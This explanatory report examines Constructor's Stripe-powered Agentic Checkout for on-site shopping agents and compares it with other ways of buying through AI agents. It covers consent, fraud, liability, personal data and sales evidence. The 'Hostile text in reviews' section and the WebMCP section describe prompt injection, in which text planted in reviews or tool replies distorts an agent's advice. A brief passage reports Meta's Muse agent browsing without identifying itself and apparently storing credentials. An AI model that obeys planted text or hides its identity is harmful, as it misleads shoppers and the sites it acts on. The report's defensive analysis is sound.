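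Cards saved at the retailer's ordinary checkout don't automatically carry over to the chat. The retailer usually stores a saved card as a token, a stand-in for the card number that works only with the processor that issued it, and Stripe can't charge another processor's token. A longtime customer might therefore have to type in a card number to pay in the chat, while a first-time visitor who uses Link wouldn't. Processors can transfer card details to one another, but that is a separate project that would affect the retailer's other payments.

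Whether a shopper earns loyalty points depends less on the payment processor than on whether the order includes the right customer number. If the order reaches the retailer as a guest purchase with only an email address, the shopper may get no points for the jacket. Spending points or using a gift card is harder, because the checkout needs the balance before it can work out the total. Even a retailer that uses Stripe everywhere could have these problems if its loyalty scheme is tied to the old checkout page.

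Stripe's managed checkout partly addresses this by letting a seller run every step through its own server and take the payment with its own processor. As of December 2026, it was in private preview in the United States, open only to selected sellers. It's also not clear that it would help Constructor's customers, who turn on Agentic Checkout by supplying Stripe credentials.

A second processor can still be worthwhile for a retailer that wants to find out whether people will pay inside a chat at all. The retailer could run Stripe for a few months on a small share of its orders and handle the refunds by hand, though this would work poorly for as much as a tenth of the business.

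### Can an Australian retailer use it?

Constructor, which works with Target Australia, says Agentic Checkout is available worldwide, but Stripe's managed checkout for agent purchases isn't available in Australia. On 6 December 2026, Stripe's guide listed 34 places where sellers could use it: the United States, Canada and 32 in Europe. A version of the guide from two weeks earlier, *Sell through agents with Agentic Commerce Suite*, had the same list.

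This would be a contradiction only if Agentic Checkout depended on the managed checkout. Stripe's ordinary embedded checkout is a separate product, and Australian businesses can use it. If Constructor puts an ordinary checkout session in its chat window, its claim to worldwide availability is reasonable, though limited to countries where Stripe opens accounts. The country list is a second reason, besides the short setup, to think Constructor chose the ordinary checkout.

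It isn't a strong reason. Companies use phrases like "available globally" loosely, and it could just mean that Constructor's sales staff will discuss the feature with retailers anywhere. The other five retailers that Bacudo names are based in the United States, Britain or France, which are all on Stripe's list, so Constructor could have built on the managed checkout and still served most of its well-known customers. It might also use different Stripe products in different countries. Target Australia's presence on the customer list doesn't prove that the feature works there.

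An Australian retailer with a working checkout in its Constructor agent would nearly settle the question, at least for Australia. Until then, a retailer outside North America and Europe should ask Constructor whether the feature works with a Stripe account from its own country and which payment methods its shoppers would see.

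## Consent, fraud and mistakes

Before charging a shopper, the checkout in Constructor's agents has to establish which card to use and that the shopper agrees to the charge. A shopper who already uses Link may need to do little more than type an email address and a short code.

### How Link recognises a returning shopper

Link checks whether the shopper already has an account by looking for a known email address, phone number or browser cookie. The shopper then receives and enters a one-time code, and Link fills in their saved card or bank details and delivery address, according to Stripe's *Faster checkout with Link*. If the retailer builds its checkout from Stripe's separate components, the code goes to the shopper's phone, according to Stripe's *Explore the Contact Details Element*.

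The saved address is especially useful in a chat because the agent doesn't have to ask for the street, city and postcode one message at a time, and the checkout can work out shipping and tax straight away. Someone buying a present still has to enter a different address.

Link had 300 million users in October 2026, according to Konrad (2026) in *Data*, well above the 200 million EMARKETER reported. Link isn't available in India, so shoppers there would need another way to pay.

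The code is evidence only that the person at the keyboard has the account holder's phone, so the retailer relies on the shopper approving the order as evidence that they want the jacket.

### Who presses the pay button

*AI shopping agents*, a guide to British consumer law by the law firm CMS, distinguishes AI that assists a shopper, who still places the order, from AI that places the order on the shopper's behalf.

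Agentic Checkout is almost certainly the first kind, since Bacudo says the shopper makes the purchase. Constructor hasn't published a picture of the payment screen, so this is an inference.

In a chat, a shopper could agree to pay without meaning to. If the agent asks "Shall I go ahead?" and the shopper types "yes", meaning that they'd like to see the total, the agent might take the payment and the shopper would have bought a jacket by accident. A button beside the total is much safer. In Britain, online sellers have to show the main features of the goods and the full price just before the shopper orders, and label the button to make it obvious that pressing it means paying. If the button doesn't make this clear, the order doesn't bind the shopper. A "yes" typed in a chat might not meet that standard.

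The difference also matters when something goes wrong. If the shopper pressed a button under the words "green, medium, $105.20", the retailer has a good record of what they agreed to. When an agent spends on its own, the bank may see the amount but not what the shopper authorised. Someone who asked for any running shoes except white ones, and got white ones, can't prove the mistake with a bank statement. Bankers discussed this problem at a conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that authorising an agent to spend doesn't authorise it to make judgements.

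### A token for one shop, $150 and one hour

Stripe designed the Shared Payment Token for purchases where the agent passes the payment to the seller. The token lets an agent start a payment without giving the seller the shopper's card number.

Suppose a shopper asks a third-party agent to buy running shoes. The agent finds a pair at a sporting goods shop for $150, including shipping and tax, and the shopper approves the purchase at 3 pm. Stripe's *Build your checkout flow for agentic commerce* divides the payment into four steps:

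1. The shopper gives the agent a card, or has already saved one there to pay for a subscription.
2. The agent asks Stripe for a token that only this shop can use, for up to $150, until 4 pm.
3. The agent sends the shop the token and the amount.
4. The shop uses the token to create a payment in its own Stripe account, and Stripe processes it.

The agent sets the payment limits. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* says the maximum should match the order total, so if a shopper was willing to spend $200 and the order came to $150, the other $50 wouldn't be at risk.

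The shop can see the card's brand and last four digits, but not the full number. A token stolen from the shop's systems would be useless at any other shop. The shop itself couldn't use it to charge $180, or to charge anything at 4:05. The agent can also cancel the token early, for example if the shopper changes their mind at 3:10 and the shop hasn't charged it yet. After the payment, Stripe notifies the agent and the shop, and refunds work as if the shopper had given the shop the card directly.

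These limits apply only to the payment. If the agent ordered the wrong size, the token would still work, because the shop, the price and the time would all be within the limits.

Tokens matter most when the agent and the seller are different businesses. Someone might use a third-party agent to buy from fifty shops a year, and sending each shop the card number would give thieves fifty more places to steal it from. Etsy and Urban Outfitters already take payments with these tokens, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*. Stripe can also give agents similar tokens from Visa and Mastercard.

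An on-site agent probably doesn't need a token. The shopper can give the card details directly to Stripe, and the retailer's Stripe account can charge the card without Constructor holding it. Bacudo doesn't mention tokens, and the setup requires the retailer's Stripe credentials, which fits this simpler design, but Constructor hasn't confirmed it. A token would make more sense if Constructor wanted to store cards itself so that shoppers could use them at every retailer with one of its agents, but Link already lets them do that.

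### Link's wallet for agents

People who want an agent to spend for them can connect it to Link. The agent sends a request to spend a certain amount at a certain shop, and the shopper approves it on the web or in Link's app. Link then gives the agent either a Shared Payment Token or a single-use card number (Stripe, *Giving agents the ability to pay*), depending on how the shop takes payment.

The shopper approves every purchase but may not catch a mistake in the order. If the approval request shows only the shop and the amount, the shopper could approve $150 for the right shop and still get the wrong shoes.

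Konrad reports that about 200 agents, including Instinct and Meta's Muse, were using Link by October 2026. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* limits the wallet to customers in the United States and Canada, while a Link help page adds Mexico, Japan and Singapore. One of the pages may be out of date.

A shopper could use the same Link account to let Muse buy printer ink and to pay for a jacket themselves in a retailer's on-site agent. Only the ink purchase would need the wallet for agents.

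### A stolen account

A thief who knows a shopper's email address can start a Link payment but can't finish it without the code sent to the shopper's phone. A thief who also has the unlocked phone can read the code, and Link will fill in the rest. Other thieves will ignore Link and type in a stolen card number.

Asking for confirmation doesn't prevent fraud, because a thief will confirm the purchase. The main safeguard is Radar, Stripe's fraud screening, which estimates how risky each payment is and can block it. Stripe's *AI shopping assistants* warns that fraudsters can use agents to test stolen credentials or look for weaknesses in a checkout at scale. A payment form inside a chat gives them another place to do this. A retailer that has tuned its ordinary checkout's fraud rules for years should make sure the chat's rules are equally good, particularly if it added Stripe just for the agent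 and is starting with the default settings.

An on-site agent has an advantage in detecting fraud because the shopper's browser is on the retailer's page, so the retailer and Stripe can examine the device and the shopper's behavior. A shop that receives a token from a third-party agent may never interact with the shopper's device. Stripe can partly make up for this by attaching risk estimates to the token, such as the likelihood that the card is stolen or that a bot is using it, along with a recommendation to block the payment or continue.

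If a fraudulent payment gets through, the real cardholder can dispute it with their bank. American law limits a cardholder's loss from credit card fraud to $50, and banks often waive even that. Debit cards have weaker protection if the owner is slow to report the theft. The retailer usually bears the loss, which here would be the jacket, the $105.20 and a dispute fee.

The loss often moves to the card's bank if the bank verified the shopper during the purchase, for instance by asking them to approve it in the bank's app. Link's code is a separate check from Stripe, so a retailer shouldn't assume it has the same effect.

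### The wrong size, or two jackets

A shopper might choose the green jacket, then type "actually, I'll take the blue one", and the agent might add the blue jacket without removing the green one from the order. The agent might also pick a large when the shopper asked for a medium.

The shopper's confirmation is the best safeguard against ordering mistakes, provided the payment screen lists the colour, size and quantity next to the total. Shoppers are fairly likely to notice an extra jacket because it roughly doubles the price, but the wrong size is easier to miss. Fraud screening won't catch either mistake, because the shopper is paying with their own card.

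The usual remedy is to return the jacket for a refund. In Britain and the European Union, shoppers can cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery for any reason, but they often have to pay the return postage. In the United States, returns depend mostly on the retailer's policy. A shopper who approved the wrong size might lose a few dollars in postage, while the retailer loses what it spent on delivery and on getting the jacket back on sale. If the order was for a medium and a large arrived, the retailer should pay all of these costs.

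A mistake is awkward to resolve when the shopper asked for a medium but approved the order without noticing that the payment screen showed a large. The retailer could argue that the shopper approved it, but that would be a poor way to treat a customer, since the mistake began with the retailer's agent. Paying for the return is also cheaper than arguing over a card dispute.

A dispute makes better sense when a retailer refuses to refund an item that doesn't match the order. The bank would want evidence from both sides. If the retailer has saved only the final order, it can show what the shopper approved but not what they asked for. The shopper might have a screenshot of the request.

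### A wrong answer that led to the purchase

A mistake in the agent's advice is harder to catch, because the shopper buys what they meant to buy. Suppose someone with a nut allergy asks the Product Insights Agent whether a face cream contains almond oil. The agent wrongly says no, the shopper pays, and the cream causes a rash. The payment was genuine and the order was correct, so neither the confirmation nor the fraud screening would have caught the mistake.

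The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the discount after the trip. Another page on the airline's website said they couldn't, and Air Canada refused to pay. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) explains that the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it had carelessly given Moffatt false information that he relied on.

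Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this, ruling that it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot", as quoted in GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises*. The correct rule was on Air Canada's site, but that didn't help the airline because customers don't have to check one part of a website against another, according to Business Law Today's account of the ruling. The same account puts the award at about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees.

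The ruling is a limited guide to Agentic Checkout. It came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. It also concerned Air Canada's own policy, which the airline could hardly claim not to know. A retailer might say that it relied on the manufacturer's list of ingredients. That would be a reasonable defence if the list was wrong, but not if the agent misread a correct list.

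British guidance is consistent with *Moffatt*. On 9 March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, advised businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal (*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026). Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, notes that this applies even if another company designed or supplied the agent, as is the case for a retailer using Constructor's software. The CMA can also fine businesses up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, which should worry a large retailer far more than an award of 650 dollars.

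Existing US law doesn't treat the agent as something that can be legally responsible, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). That leaves responsibility with the businesses and people involved.

The shopper with the rash should therefore start with the retailer. A refund for the cream is the easiest thing to get, but the retailer might also have to pay compensation for the injury. It could then try to recover some of the money from Constructor if their contract allows it, though software companies often limit how much they will pay. A card dispute is a weaker option, because the cream matched its label and the bank might decide that the retailer delivered what it sold.

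Many chatbots carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. *Moffatt* didn't settle whether such a notice would protect a retailer. The notice would probably do little to protect a retailer that invites shoppers to ask about ingredients and then gives a confident, wrong answer about an allergy. For some questions, it is safest to show the ingredient list and let the shopper read it.

### Hostile text in reviews

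The Product Insights Agent reads customer reviews, which strangers write. Home of Direct Commerce's *Constructor showcases AI Product Insights Agent (PIA)* lists them among the agent's "retailer-approved sources", but a retailer may approve reviews as a source without reading every one. A review might contain text meant to influence the agent rather than human readers. Language models don't reliably separate the material they read from the instructions they should follow, a weakness that security researchers call prompt injection.

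The harm depends on what the agent can do. If it could spend money by itself, a hostile review might cause a purchase that nobody wanted, and the limits on a Shared Payment Token would cap the loss. If Agentic Checkout works as it appears to, the shopper has to approve the payment, so a review alone can't cause a purchase. It can still distort the agent's advice, and the agent might praise a bad product, invent a fault in a competing one, or leave out a safety warning.

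Adding the checkout makes this somewhat worse, because a shopper who had to visit a cart page and a separate checkout had more time to notice that something was wrong. People who are used to paying in the chat may also be less suspicious if a message there asks for their card number. The retailer should make sure shoppers enter card details only in Stripe's form, and tell them so.

Fraud screening won't catch a purchase caused by a misleading review, because the payment is real. A shopper who buys the wrong thing this way is in the same position as the shopper with the face cream, and would ask the retailer for a refund. A brand that loses sales to false claims about its products may never find out why. The retailer can screen reviews before the agent reads them, or let only confirmed buyers post them. Constructor could also test its agent with hostile reviews and publish the results, which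 would give retailers more information than a general promise of security.

### What Constructor says about personal data

Before it launched the checkout, Constructor promised to keep personally identifiable information away from language models. At that time, shoppers had much less reason to give an agent their name and address.

Constructor describes some of its protections on a separate page about the data it collects. Software scans free text for anything that looks like an email address, phone number or card number, and blocks it. Constructor identifies each browser with a random code and shortens the browser's IP address before storing it. Retailers can also send their own customer numbers. Constructor strongly encourages them to scramble these first, but doesn't say they must.

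Pattern matching is good at finding a 16-digit card number but much worse at finding personal information that has no fixed format, such as a child's name. The page also describes data from searches, category pages and recommendations but doesn't mention conversations with the agents, so it's unclear whether the same filter runs before a shopper's message reaches a language model.

"Personally identifiable" is also narrower than it may sound. Under European law, information can be personal even if it's linked to a random code instead of a name. Constructor could keep its promise, in the ordinary sense of the term, and still send a language model a conversation about someone's pregnancy.

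The card details can bypass the language model, but it is less certain whether the rest of the order does. Constructor records purchases if the retailer has set that up, but it doesn't say what information it receives from a sale through Agentic Checkout, how long it keeps that information, or whether it becomes part of the conversation.

If Link fills in the delivery address, or the shopper types it into a Stripe form, the language model does not need it. If the agent asks for it in the chat, the address becomes part of the conversation, and the agent may use it again when interpreting the next message. A shopper who types "send it to my sister Anna at 14 Elm Street" has shared the name and address of someone who may never have visited the site.

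## Other ways to buy through an AI agent

A retailer can sell through AI in several ways besides putting a checkout in its own chat window. Suppose a shopper wants running shoes with good arch support for under $150. They could ask the agent on a sporting goods shop's website, ask ChatGPT, have an agent in their browser buy a pair from the shop, or open the shop's own agent inside ChatGPT. They might get the same shoes at the same price each time, but the designs differ in which companies see the question, handle the card and can sell to the shopper again.

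| Design | Who runs the agent | Who shows the checkout | Who holds the payment details | Who keeps the customer relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in an on-site agent, such as Agentic Checkout | The retailer, often with a supplier's software | The retailer, in its chat window | The retailer's payment processor or a wallet such as Link | The retailer |
| Payment in a third-party chatbot | The chatbot company | The chatbot company | The chatbot company or its payment processor | The retailer has the order, the chatbot company has the conversation |
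| Browser agent at the retailer's own checkout | The company behind the agent | The retailer, on its usual page | Usually a wallet such as Shop Pay or Link | Mostly the retailer, though the agent's company also knows what the shopper wanted |
| Retailer's agent inside someone else's chatbot | The retailer | The retailer | The retailer or its payment processor | Mostly the retailer, though the chatbot company controls access |

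The retailer is normally the merchant of record in all four, so a shopper returns shoes that don't fit to that retailer. But a shop with its own agent can learn that the shopper has flat feet and is training for a marathon, while a shop that gets the order from a chatbot may learn only a size and an address.

### Payment in a third-party chatbot

ChatGPT can recommend running shoes from what it finds online, but it needs the shop to confirm that a size 9 is in stock and what delivery costs. A chatbot that takes payment therefore has to exchange messages with the shop's server. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard from Stripe and OpenAI, defines a common format for these messages, so developers don't have to design a new one for each chatbot and shop.

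The standard covers carts, checkout, payment and order updates, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. In this example, the chatbot asks the shop's server to create a checkout for the shoes, and the server replies with a price and delivery options. The shopper picks standard delivery, the chatbot updates the checkout, and the server returns a new total. Once the shopper approves it, the chatbot sends a payment token and the shop completes the order. The shop later sends updates about delivery or a refund, so the shopper can ask the chatbot where the shoes are. The protocol also lets an agent act for a shopper who has an account with the shop, which might fix the missing loyalty points if the shop supports it.

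The Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google introduced in January 2026 with Shopify and several large retailers, does much the same job. A shop publishes a profile at a standard address on its website, listing what an agent can do there and how it can pay. An agent that has never dealt with the shop can then read the profile and start a cart.

When an agent can't finish a purchase, the protocol lets the shop reply with a link to its own checkout, with the items and details already filled in, according to Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents*. In Shopify's recommended sequence, the shopper finishes the purchase on the shop's site, although Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP* says trusted agents can complete it themselves.

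Stripe's Agentic Commerce Suite, which includes the managed checkout described earlier, takes over much of the work of connecting a shop to several AI agents and updating each connection when an agent's requirements change. Stripe's *Introducing the Agentic Commerce Suite* describes how one catalogue upload serves every supported agent. commercetools lists ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity among the agents a seller can reach this way. It also says the suite is meant for sellers that process payments through Stripe, so using it ties a retailer more closely to one processor.

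ChatGPT has pulled back from taking payments. Its Instant Checkout began with Etsy sellers in September 2025, using the Agentic Commerce Protocol. By March 2026, Shopify was telling Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that shoppers would find its merchants' products in ChatGPT but pay on the merchant's store, in a browser inside the phone app or in a new tab on a computer. Constructor is therefore offering retailers a form of in-chat payment that ChatGPT tried and withdrew, though shoppers already on a retailer's website may be more willing to pay in a chat there.

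### Browser agents and WebMCP

A browser agent can buy from a shop that hasn't joined any scheme, because it uses the ordinary website. But clicking through pages made for people is slow and can go wrong in many ways. Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce* lists failures such as choosing the wrong product, misreading the price, missing the tax and getting stuck at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

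With WebMCP, the page offers the agent named tools instead. Engineers at Google and Microsoft drafted this proposed web standard, and Chrome has been running a trial since June 2026, according to News Wire's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026). The browser in ChatGPT's desktop app supports it too, as PayPal's *WebMCP is here* (2026) reports.

Shopify's *Web MCP tools* describes how this works in a shop. To find the running shoes, the agent calls `search_catalog`, which returns products, prices and availability as data. Another tool opens a product's page with the right colour selected. The agent then uses `update_cart` to put the shoes in the cart and `proceed_to_checkout` to go to checkout. All of this happens in the tab the shopper is looking at.

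The cart tool sensibly rejects the agent's update if the shopper has changed the cart since the agent last read it, and returns the current cart instead. For example, this keeps the agent from restoring a pair of socks the shopper has just removed. The check prevents some mistaken orders, but the agent can still choose an unsuitable product, such as a shoe that's too narrow.

WebMCP doesn't solve the problem of hostile text either. Shopify warns developers that text from merchants and other people in a tool's reply can contain prompt injection, and says agents should treat it as data, not instructions. That's good advice, but language models don't reliably do this, which is also a problem when Constructor's agents read customer reviews.

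### How much WebMCP helps

Stripe has added WebMCP to Stripe Checkout, its ready-made payment page. Stripe's *Agentic commerce* says that this makes checkout 39% faster for agents and helps browser agents complete checkouts without a CAPTCHA 98% of the time. It doesn't specify which agents Stripe tested, how many checkouts they attempted or what Stripe compared them with.

Both numbers are hard to interpret without that information. If an agent used to take 60 seconds, "39% faster" could mean that it now takes about 37 seconds, or that it works at 1.39 times the speed and takes about 43. The 98% could be the share of all attempts that ended in a purchase with no CAPTCHA, or only the share in which no CAPTCHA appeared, some of which may have failed for other reasons. Stripe gives no figure for agents without WebMCP, so the improvement could be large or small. Stripe can also decide when its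 own payment page shows a CAPTCHA, so the 98% partly measures how willing Stripe is to let agents through.

Shopify has published more about its own test. Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) compares agents using WebMCP with agents operating the page through ordinary browser automation:

| | WebMCP | Browser automation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 10.3 seconds | 27.4 seconds |
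| Successful checkouts | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Cost | 58% lower | |

The speed difference is big enough to believe, even though Shopify ran the test in its own test shops. The difference in reliability is less certain. If the two methods were equally reliable, all four failures in the 120 attempts would fall on browser automation by chance about 6% of the time. A method that fails once in fifty attempts would also get through sixty without a failure about 30% of the time. Real shops are probably harder, because they have pop-ups, age checks and add-on apps that a test shop may lack.

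Saving 17 seconds makes little difference to a shopper, particularly if the agent is working in the background. The lower cost may matter more. Shopify argues that structured tools would let a simple model do the shopping, perhaps one running on the shopper's own phone or computer.

These figures compare two ways for software to get through a payment page. They don't measure Agentic Checkout, and in Constructor's agents a person almost certainly makes the payment.

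### Shopify's September and October releases

Shopify added WebMCP tools for browsing and carts to most of its shops in August 2026. On 28 September it extended them to the checkout, so a browser agent can now fill in the address, choose a delivery option, apply a discount code and place the order once the shopper confirms it.

At that point, according to News Wire, the agent can't change what is in the order or type in a new card. It can use a card the shopper has already saved in Shop Pay, Shopify's wallet, or enter a billing address and let the shopper choose how to pay. If the bank wants to verify the shopper, the shopper has to take over from the agent.

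Shopify makes the agent's developer responsible for showing the shopper the order and total and getting permission to buy. A careless developer could treat "looks good" as permission. In an on-site agent, the retailer can put its own pay button next to the total, so it doesn't have to rely on another company's software to get permission. The limits on cards and items reduce the harm from a badly built browser agent, but an order for the wrong shoes on a saved card would still go through.

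Shopify's Shop MCP, which went live on 13 October, is for agents that don't start at a particular shop. It lets an agent search more than a billion products from Shopify's merchants, build a cart and open the checkout at the merchant's store. The order can't go through until the shopper approves the amount and the payment method, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents*. Someone who has never heard of the sporting goods shop could therefore buy shoes from it, whereas an on-site agent only reaches people who have already found the site.

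Shopify switched the tools on for its shops in the September release, which left retailers with little to do. News Wire found no documented way to turn them off, but Shopify now documents an off switch for the browsing and cart tools in shops built with Hydrogen, its kit for custom storefronts. Agentic Checkout, by contrast, stays off until the retailer adds its Stripe credentials.

### Shops that turn agents away

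Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its store on 21 September 2026. News Wire reports that Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse was coming, that the agent didn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to be storing customers' credentials. On the same day, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, announced that Muse would be able to pay with Shop Pay at every Shopify store.

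Amazon has its own shopping assistant and sells a lot of advertising to people browsing its site, so it loses out when an agent browses for them. Shopify earns money when its merchants make sales, wherever the shopper started. Amazon's complaint about identification is still fair, because a shop can't apply different rules to a helpful agent and a fraudulent one if both look like an ordinary visitor. Shopify asks browser agents to sign their requests so that a site can check who is behind them, and gives agents more or less access depending on how they identify themselves.

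A shop can also block agents by accident. Walmart is a Muse partner and wants the orders, but in October its site was blocking the agent with a button meant to check that visitors are human. A retailer's security team may have spent years keeping programs out of the checkout, and now the sales team wants some of them let in. On-site agents mostly avoid this problem because the shopper is using the site in person.

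### Walmart's Sparky inside ChatGPT

Walmart has also tried placing its own agent, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, a move it announced in March 2026. Shoppers connect their Walmart account, so items they add to the cart in ChatGPT also appear in their Walmart cart, and they pay through Walmart's checkout.

This gives Walmart much of what it would have on its own site. Walmart chooses which products Sparky recommends, can use the shopper's history and already has their address and saved card. It also reaches people who would otherwise have talked only to ChatGPT. But OpenAI decides how shoppers find Sparky and what Sparky can do inside ChatGPT. If OpenAI changes those rules or starts charging for a better position, Walmart has to accept the new terms or leave.

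The design probably suits Walmart better than our sporting goods shop. People think of Walmart when they need detergent, and many already have an account there. Few would connect an account at a shop they use once every two years, so that shop would do better if ChatGPT recommended its shoes and linked to them.

Constructor's announced plans for Agentic Checkout don't include outside chatbots, so a retailer that wanted its Constructor agent to work inside ChatGPT would need some other arrangement.

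Walmart uses several designs. It runs Sparky on its own site, has brought it to ChatGPT and wants orders from Muse. Other large retailers will probably do the same for a while, since nobody knows yet where people will prefer to shop. Smaller retailers have to choose more carefully, because each design needs testing, customer service and someone to fix it when it breaks.

### Was Constructor first?

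Constructor's claim to be the first with a Stripe-powered checkout in an on-site agent depends heavily on the words "Stripe-powered" and "on-site".

Wizard, which runs a shopping agent covering products from many retailers, offered payment through Stripe in March 2026, seven months before Constructor. This doesn't contradict Constructor's claim to be first, which covers only retailers' own agents. Wizard is a third-party agent, since shoppers go to it instead of to the retailer. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, also a third-party service, offered payment through Stripe even earlier.

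Custom-built agents are a stronger reason to doubt the claim. Stripe's *Agent-ready retail* suggests that retailers build a shopping assistant into their own site and use Payment Links, which open a Stripe payment page, inside the chat. Stripe has offered developers a toolkit for connecting language models to its payments since November 2024. A small shop with one good developer could have built an agent that recommended a product and posted a payment link, without attracting outside notice.

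Whether a payment link counts depends on what "built in" means, since a link normally opens a separate page, while Agentic Checkout keeps the shopper in the conversation. In the Stripe talk that mentions website assistants, the speaker says that many companies are experimenting with embedded checkouts, but doesn't say whether any of those assistants take payment. Shopify's payment service also runs partly on Stripe, so an on-site agent that opened a Shopify shop's checkout inside the chat could have been using Stripe without anyone advertising it.

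Constructor's claim to be first is believable if it means that Constructor was the first supplier to sell large retailers a ready-made on-site agent with a built-in Stripe checkout. No earlier product of that kind is publicly known. If the claim covers every retailer's website in the world, it would be nearly impossible to prove, and Constructor hasn't published any evidence that it tried.

Being first probably won't help Constructor much for long. In late November 2026, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, added Stripe, PayPal and Amazon Pay to its service for building agents. A retailer with its own developers can use services like this to build an agent that takes payments instead of buying one from Constructor. The retailer would still need good product data, a way to rank products and a connection to its order system. Constructor has worked on its ranking for a decade,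 and a rival would find the ranking much harder to copy than the payment form.

### Following shoppers who come from ChatGPT

An on-site agent can only help shoppers who reach the retailer's site, and more shoppers now start their search in an outside AI service. Constructor's Commerce AEO tracks which visits from those services end in a sale. AEO usually stands for "answer engine optimization", which means getting AI services to mention a company or its products.

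Suppose 1,000 people visit the sporting goods shop from ChatGPT in a month and 40 of them buy something. That is a conversion rate of 4%, compared with 3% for the shop's other visitors, so the shop might decide to spend more time on the product descriptions that ChatGPT reads, even if ChatGPT accounts for a small share of its visits. If visitors from ChatGPT mostly looked at trail shoes and left, the shop could check whether ChatGPT was quoting an old price.

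Constructor already collects the clickstream on its customers' sites, so once it knows that a visit began in ChatGPT, it can connect that visit to the searches, product pages and purchases that follow. Constructor hasn't explained how it identifies where a visit came from. Websites usually use the address of the previous page or a label in the link.

Both methods miss some shoppers. A shopper who reads ChatGPT's advice on a phone and types the shop's name into a laptop the next day will look like someone who came on their own. A browser agent may look like an ordinary visitor if it doesn't identify itself, which Amazon said was the case with Muse. A shopper who buys inside a chatbot may never visit the shop's site, so the shop would have to find the purchase in its orders.

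A 4% conversion rate also doesn't show that ChatGPT persuaded anyone. Some of those 40 buyers may have already chosen their shoes and asked ChatGPT only for a link. Without ChatGPT, they might have found the shop through a search engine. To estimate how many sales ChatGPT adds, the shop would need to compare similar products or periods with and without ChatGPT's recommendations, which is difficult because another company controls them.

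## Does paying inside the conversation increase sales?

Constructor's case for Agentic Checkout depends on three claims: shoppers leave between choosing a product and paying for it, the move to a separate checkout causes some of that loss, and paying in the agent prevents it without driving other shoppers away. Even if all three are true, the increase in sales could be small.

Suppose 1,000 people use a retailer's agent and 100 of them choose a product with its help. If 60 of those pay through the ordinary checkout, the conversion rate among agent users is 6.0%. Of the 40 who leave, perhaps 30 dislike the delivery charge, want to compare prices elsewhere or never meant to buy today, and only the other 10 give up because of the extra screens. If Agentic Checkout keeps all 10 but deters 4 people who would have used the ordinary checkout, 66 people pay and the rate rises to 6.6%.

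Those numbers are invented because, as of early December 2026, neither Constructor nor any retailer has published a measurement of how Agentic Checkout affects sales. The available evidence comes from ordinary checkouts, ChatGPT's attempt at in-chat payment, and Constructor's agents before the launch.

### Why shoppers leave before paying

Constructor's *Product Insights Agent* claims that more than half of the shoppers who reach an item's page leave without buying, often because they can't find answers to their questions. Most of those shoppers haven't chosen anything yet. An agent could answer their questions and then send them to the ordinary checkout, so the figure supports having an agent but not taking payment inside it.

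Stripe and WooCommerce's *WooCommerce Stripe Payment Gateway* gives a more relevant figure. It advertises 11.9% more revenue from an improved checkout page that offers 23 payment methods, including Link. This is a seller's figure for its own product, but a clumsy checkout plausibly does lose sales. A retailer can fix that without moving checkout into a chat, though. Shoppers who use Link on an ordinary checkout page also avoid typing in a card number. Retailers that have already made these improvements therefore have less to gain from Agentic Checkout.

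The gain should be largest on phones, where filling in forms is most annoying. Phones and other mobile devices accounted for 59.0% of American online sales on Cyber Monday 2026, up from 54.3% three years earlier, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). But a payment form on a phone covers most of the conversation, so a shopper may hardly notice whether it opened inside the agent or on a new page.

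### The short life of Instant Checkout

ChatGPT's Instant Checkout is the closest thing to a real trial of paying in a chat. OpenAI and Stripe launched it in September 2025. *How OpenAI and Stripe’s latest move could blow up online shopping* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Etsy's American sellers would come first and that more than a million Shopify merchants would soon follow. Walmart joined in November with about 200,000 products, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*.

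On 3 March 2026, Shopify's president told an investor conference that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, far short of the expected million (Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*). OpenAI removed Instant Checkout the next day, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that the first version hadn't given merchants enough flexibility and that they could use their own checkouts instead.

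A shortage of shops explains some of the poor sales, but probably not all. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) reports that Etsy had millions of items for sale in ChatGPT and still didn't get many orders. A person familiar with the project told The Information that people were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there.

Walmart gave the only hard number. Daniel Danker, who runs its product design and AI work, told WIRED that conversion rates were three times lower for products sold inside ChatGPT than for those that required a click through to Walmart's website. "Three times lower" presumably means a third as high. PPC Land dates the interview to 18 March.

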